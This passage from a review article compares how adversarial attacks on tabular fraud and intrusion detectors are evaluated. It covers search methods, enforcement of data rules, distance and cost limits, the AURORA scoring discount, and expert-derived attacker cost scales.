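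With the limit and the rules fixed, measured accuracy depended heavily on the quality of the search. On loan data, an earlier gradient attack left one network's accuracy unchanged at 68.3%, while Simonetto and colleagues' improved version reduced it to 0.2%. The improved attack halves its step size when progress stalls, keeps some momentum from earlier steps and repairs broken relationships between features after each step. On botnet data, it had no effect on any of five networks, so a tester using it alone would have called them robust. Their full method adds an evolutionary search and lowered accuracy by up to 96.1 points more than the gradient attack alone, presumably on that dataset.

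Zeng and colleagues showed in FraudBench, in August 2026, how much the treatment of data rules matters. In their loan data, the monthly instalment has to equal

L · r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

for a loan of L at a monthly interest rate r over t months. A $10,000 loan at 1% over 36 months has an instalment of $332. If the attack lowers the loan to $9,500 and leaves the instalment alone, the record is invalid, because the correct figure is now $316. An attacker who recomputes the instalment after every step avoids the problem.

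The table shows the average number of attacks that changed the decision and obeyed the rules, and the area under the precision-recall curve for IEEE-CIS, which was 0.433 without an attack. Every row used the same network and the same L∞ limit of 0.1.

| Attack | Valid successes, loans | Valid successes, IEEE-CIS | Precision-recall area, IEEE-CIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the rules | 3.7 | 0 | 0.075 |
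| Repairs the record after each step | 2,071.0 | 93.7 | 0.079 |
| Repairs, and changes only permitted fields | 2,832.3 | 4.3 | 0.412 |

An attacker who follows the data rules fools the loan model thousands of times, but a tester who only discarded invalid attacks afterwards would conclude that the model is almost impossible to fool. On IEEE-CIS, by contrast, restricting the attacker to fields that a customer controls made the attacks much less damaging. The same detector can therefore appear to lose 83% of its performance or 5%, depending on which fields the tester lets the attacker change.

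FraudBench's distance limit also excludes the purchases in the payment example. FraudBench one-hot encodes categories, so a limit of 0.1 lets the attacker lower the entry for Visa only from 1 to 0.9 and raise the one for Mastercard only from 0 to 0.1. The repair step then sets the largest entry to 1 and the others to 0, which restores Visa. This attacker can never switch categories, even when the switch costs 10 cents. An L2 limit of 0.5 would have the same effect on plain one-hot features, since a complete switch covers a distance of about 1.41.

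In November 2026, Silva and colleagues took a different approach with AURORA, a testing tool that runs attacks first and discounts unrealistic ones afterwards. An attack keeps its full weight up to a distance of

2C + Σⱼ |median of feature j|,

where C is the number of categorical features. Beyond that, its weight shrinks, and invalid categories add a further penalty. On a network intrusion detector, one image attack changed 81.8% of predictions before the discount and 0.12% after it. A version of the same attack that produced valid categories changed 42.9% and lost nothing.

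The discount can make a weak classifier look strong. AURORA gave the detector a worst-case robustness score of 73 out of 100 when the attacks ignored data rules, and 13 when they obeyed them. Silva and colleagues warn against reading the higher score as real robustness. The distance also ignores prices, since every category switch uses 2 units. The limit allows 2 units per categorical feature, so the thief could change the device, email address and card even without the discount.

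Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026) tested models that learn from many tables in advance and then classify new rows by comparing them with labelled examples. They used L∞ limits from 0.05 to 0.5, let the attacker change every feature and enforced no relationships between features. They also measured how often random noise of the same size changed the prediction. For one model, TabICL, the attack's success rate was 35 percentage points higher than that of noise at a limit of 0.05, but less than 1 point higher at 0.5. The attack's high success rate at the larger limit therefore reflects the model's sensitivity to almost any disturbance of that size. Nassiri and colleagues don't claim that real network traffic could produce these changes.

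| Work | Attacker's limit | Data rules |
|---|---|---|
| CaFA | size relative to range, few changes | mined from data |
| Allagan and colleagues | total cost in units of time | features can only move towards "legitimate" |
| Nishad and colleagues | smallest L2 distance | given or learned from data |
| Simonetto and colleagues, TabularBench | L2 distance | specified for each dataset |
| Zeng and colleagues | L∞ distance | ignored, checked afterwards or enforced |
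| Silva and colleagues | none during the attack, distance discount afterwards | ignored or enforced |
| Nassiri and colleagues | L∞ distance | feature ranges only |

In these studies, results can change from near-total robustness to near-total failure depending on the search method, the data rules and which fields can be changed, even at a fixed distance. None of the studies attacks the same classifier under both a distance limit and a price list, so they don't measure how much that choice matters by itself.

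### What real attackers pay

There is little published evidence of what attackers actually spend. The phishing study reports how long campaigns last, and the 2022 price list includes some darknet prices, but neither shows what a successful fraudster spent to get past a detector.

The closest substitute is the judgment of fraud experts. For *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023), Melo, Bravo and colleagues at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection, interviewed domain experts about the relative difficulty of different changes and turned the answers into a scale from 0 to 100.

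| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the IP address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time of the payment | up to 18 |
| Amount | up to 26 |
| New card of the same type | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

Melo and colleagues call the values well motivated but illustrative. On their scale, a different card costs about 16 times as much as disguising the network, while on the 2022 list a card costs 200 times as much as disguising the device. On both lists, all the cheap disguises together cost less than a card. If those are the only options, an attacker with a growing budget can afford the same combinations in roughly the same order under either list.

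The experts also included a cost that darknet listings leave out. A thief who tries different amounts risks getting several stolen cards blocked, so raising or lowering the amount has a cost. In the 2022 experiments, raising the amount by a dollar simply cost a dollar.

The study used about 34 million online card payments from a real processing network, of which 1.2% were fraudulent. Its detector relied on around 250 features that a production system computes from the raw payment, such as how often a card has been used in the past 24 hours. A thief can't edit that count directly, but using a new card resets it to 1. Melo and colleagues therefore assigned costs to changes in the raw payment and then updated the computed features, estimating the ones they couldn't calculate exactly.

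They trained boosted trees against attackers with a limited total cost by changing 5% of the fraudulent payments in the training data. They measured performance by how well the detector caught fraud while flagging at most 1% of honest payments. Moderate attacks lowered the ordinary detector's performance by about 30%, and very strong ones reduced it to the level of guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this loss but lowered performance on unaltered payments by 4 to 7%.

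The budget mattered mainly when it allowed a new kind of change. Detectors trained with budgets of 65 and 82 were about equally robust, since both are enough for a new card. A detector trained with a budget of 30, which is too little for any card, did better against attackers with small budgets.

This work applied cost-bounded training to production data, with costs based on what specialists believed fraudsters find difficult. The attackers were still simulated, and Melo and colleagues leave testing on data from before and after a real change in fraudsters' behaviour to future work.
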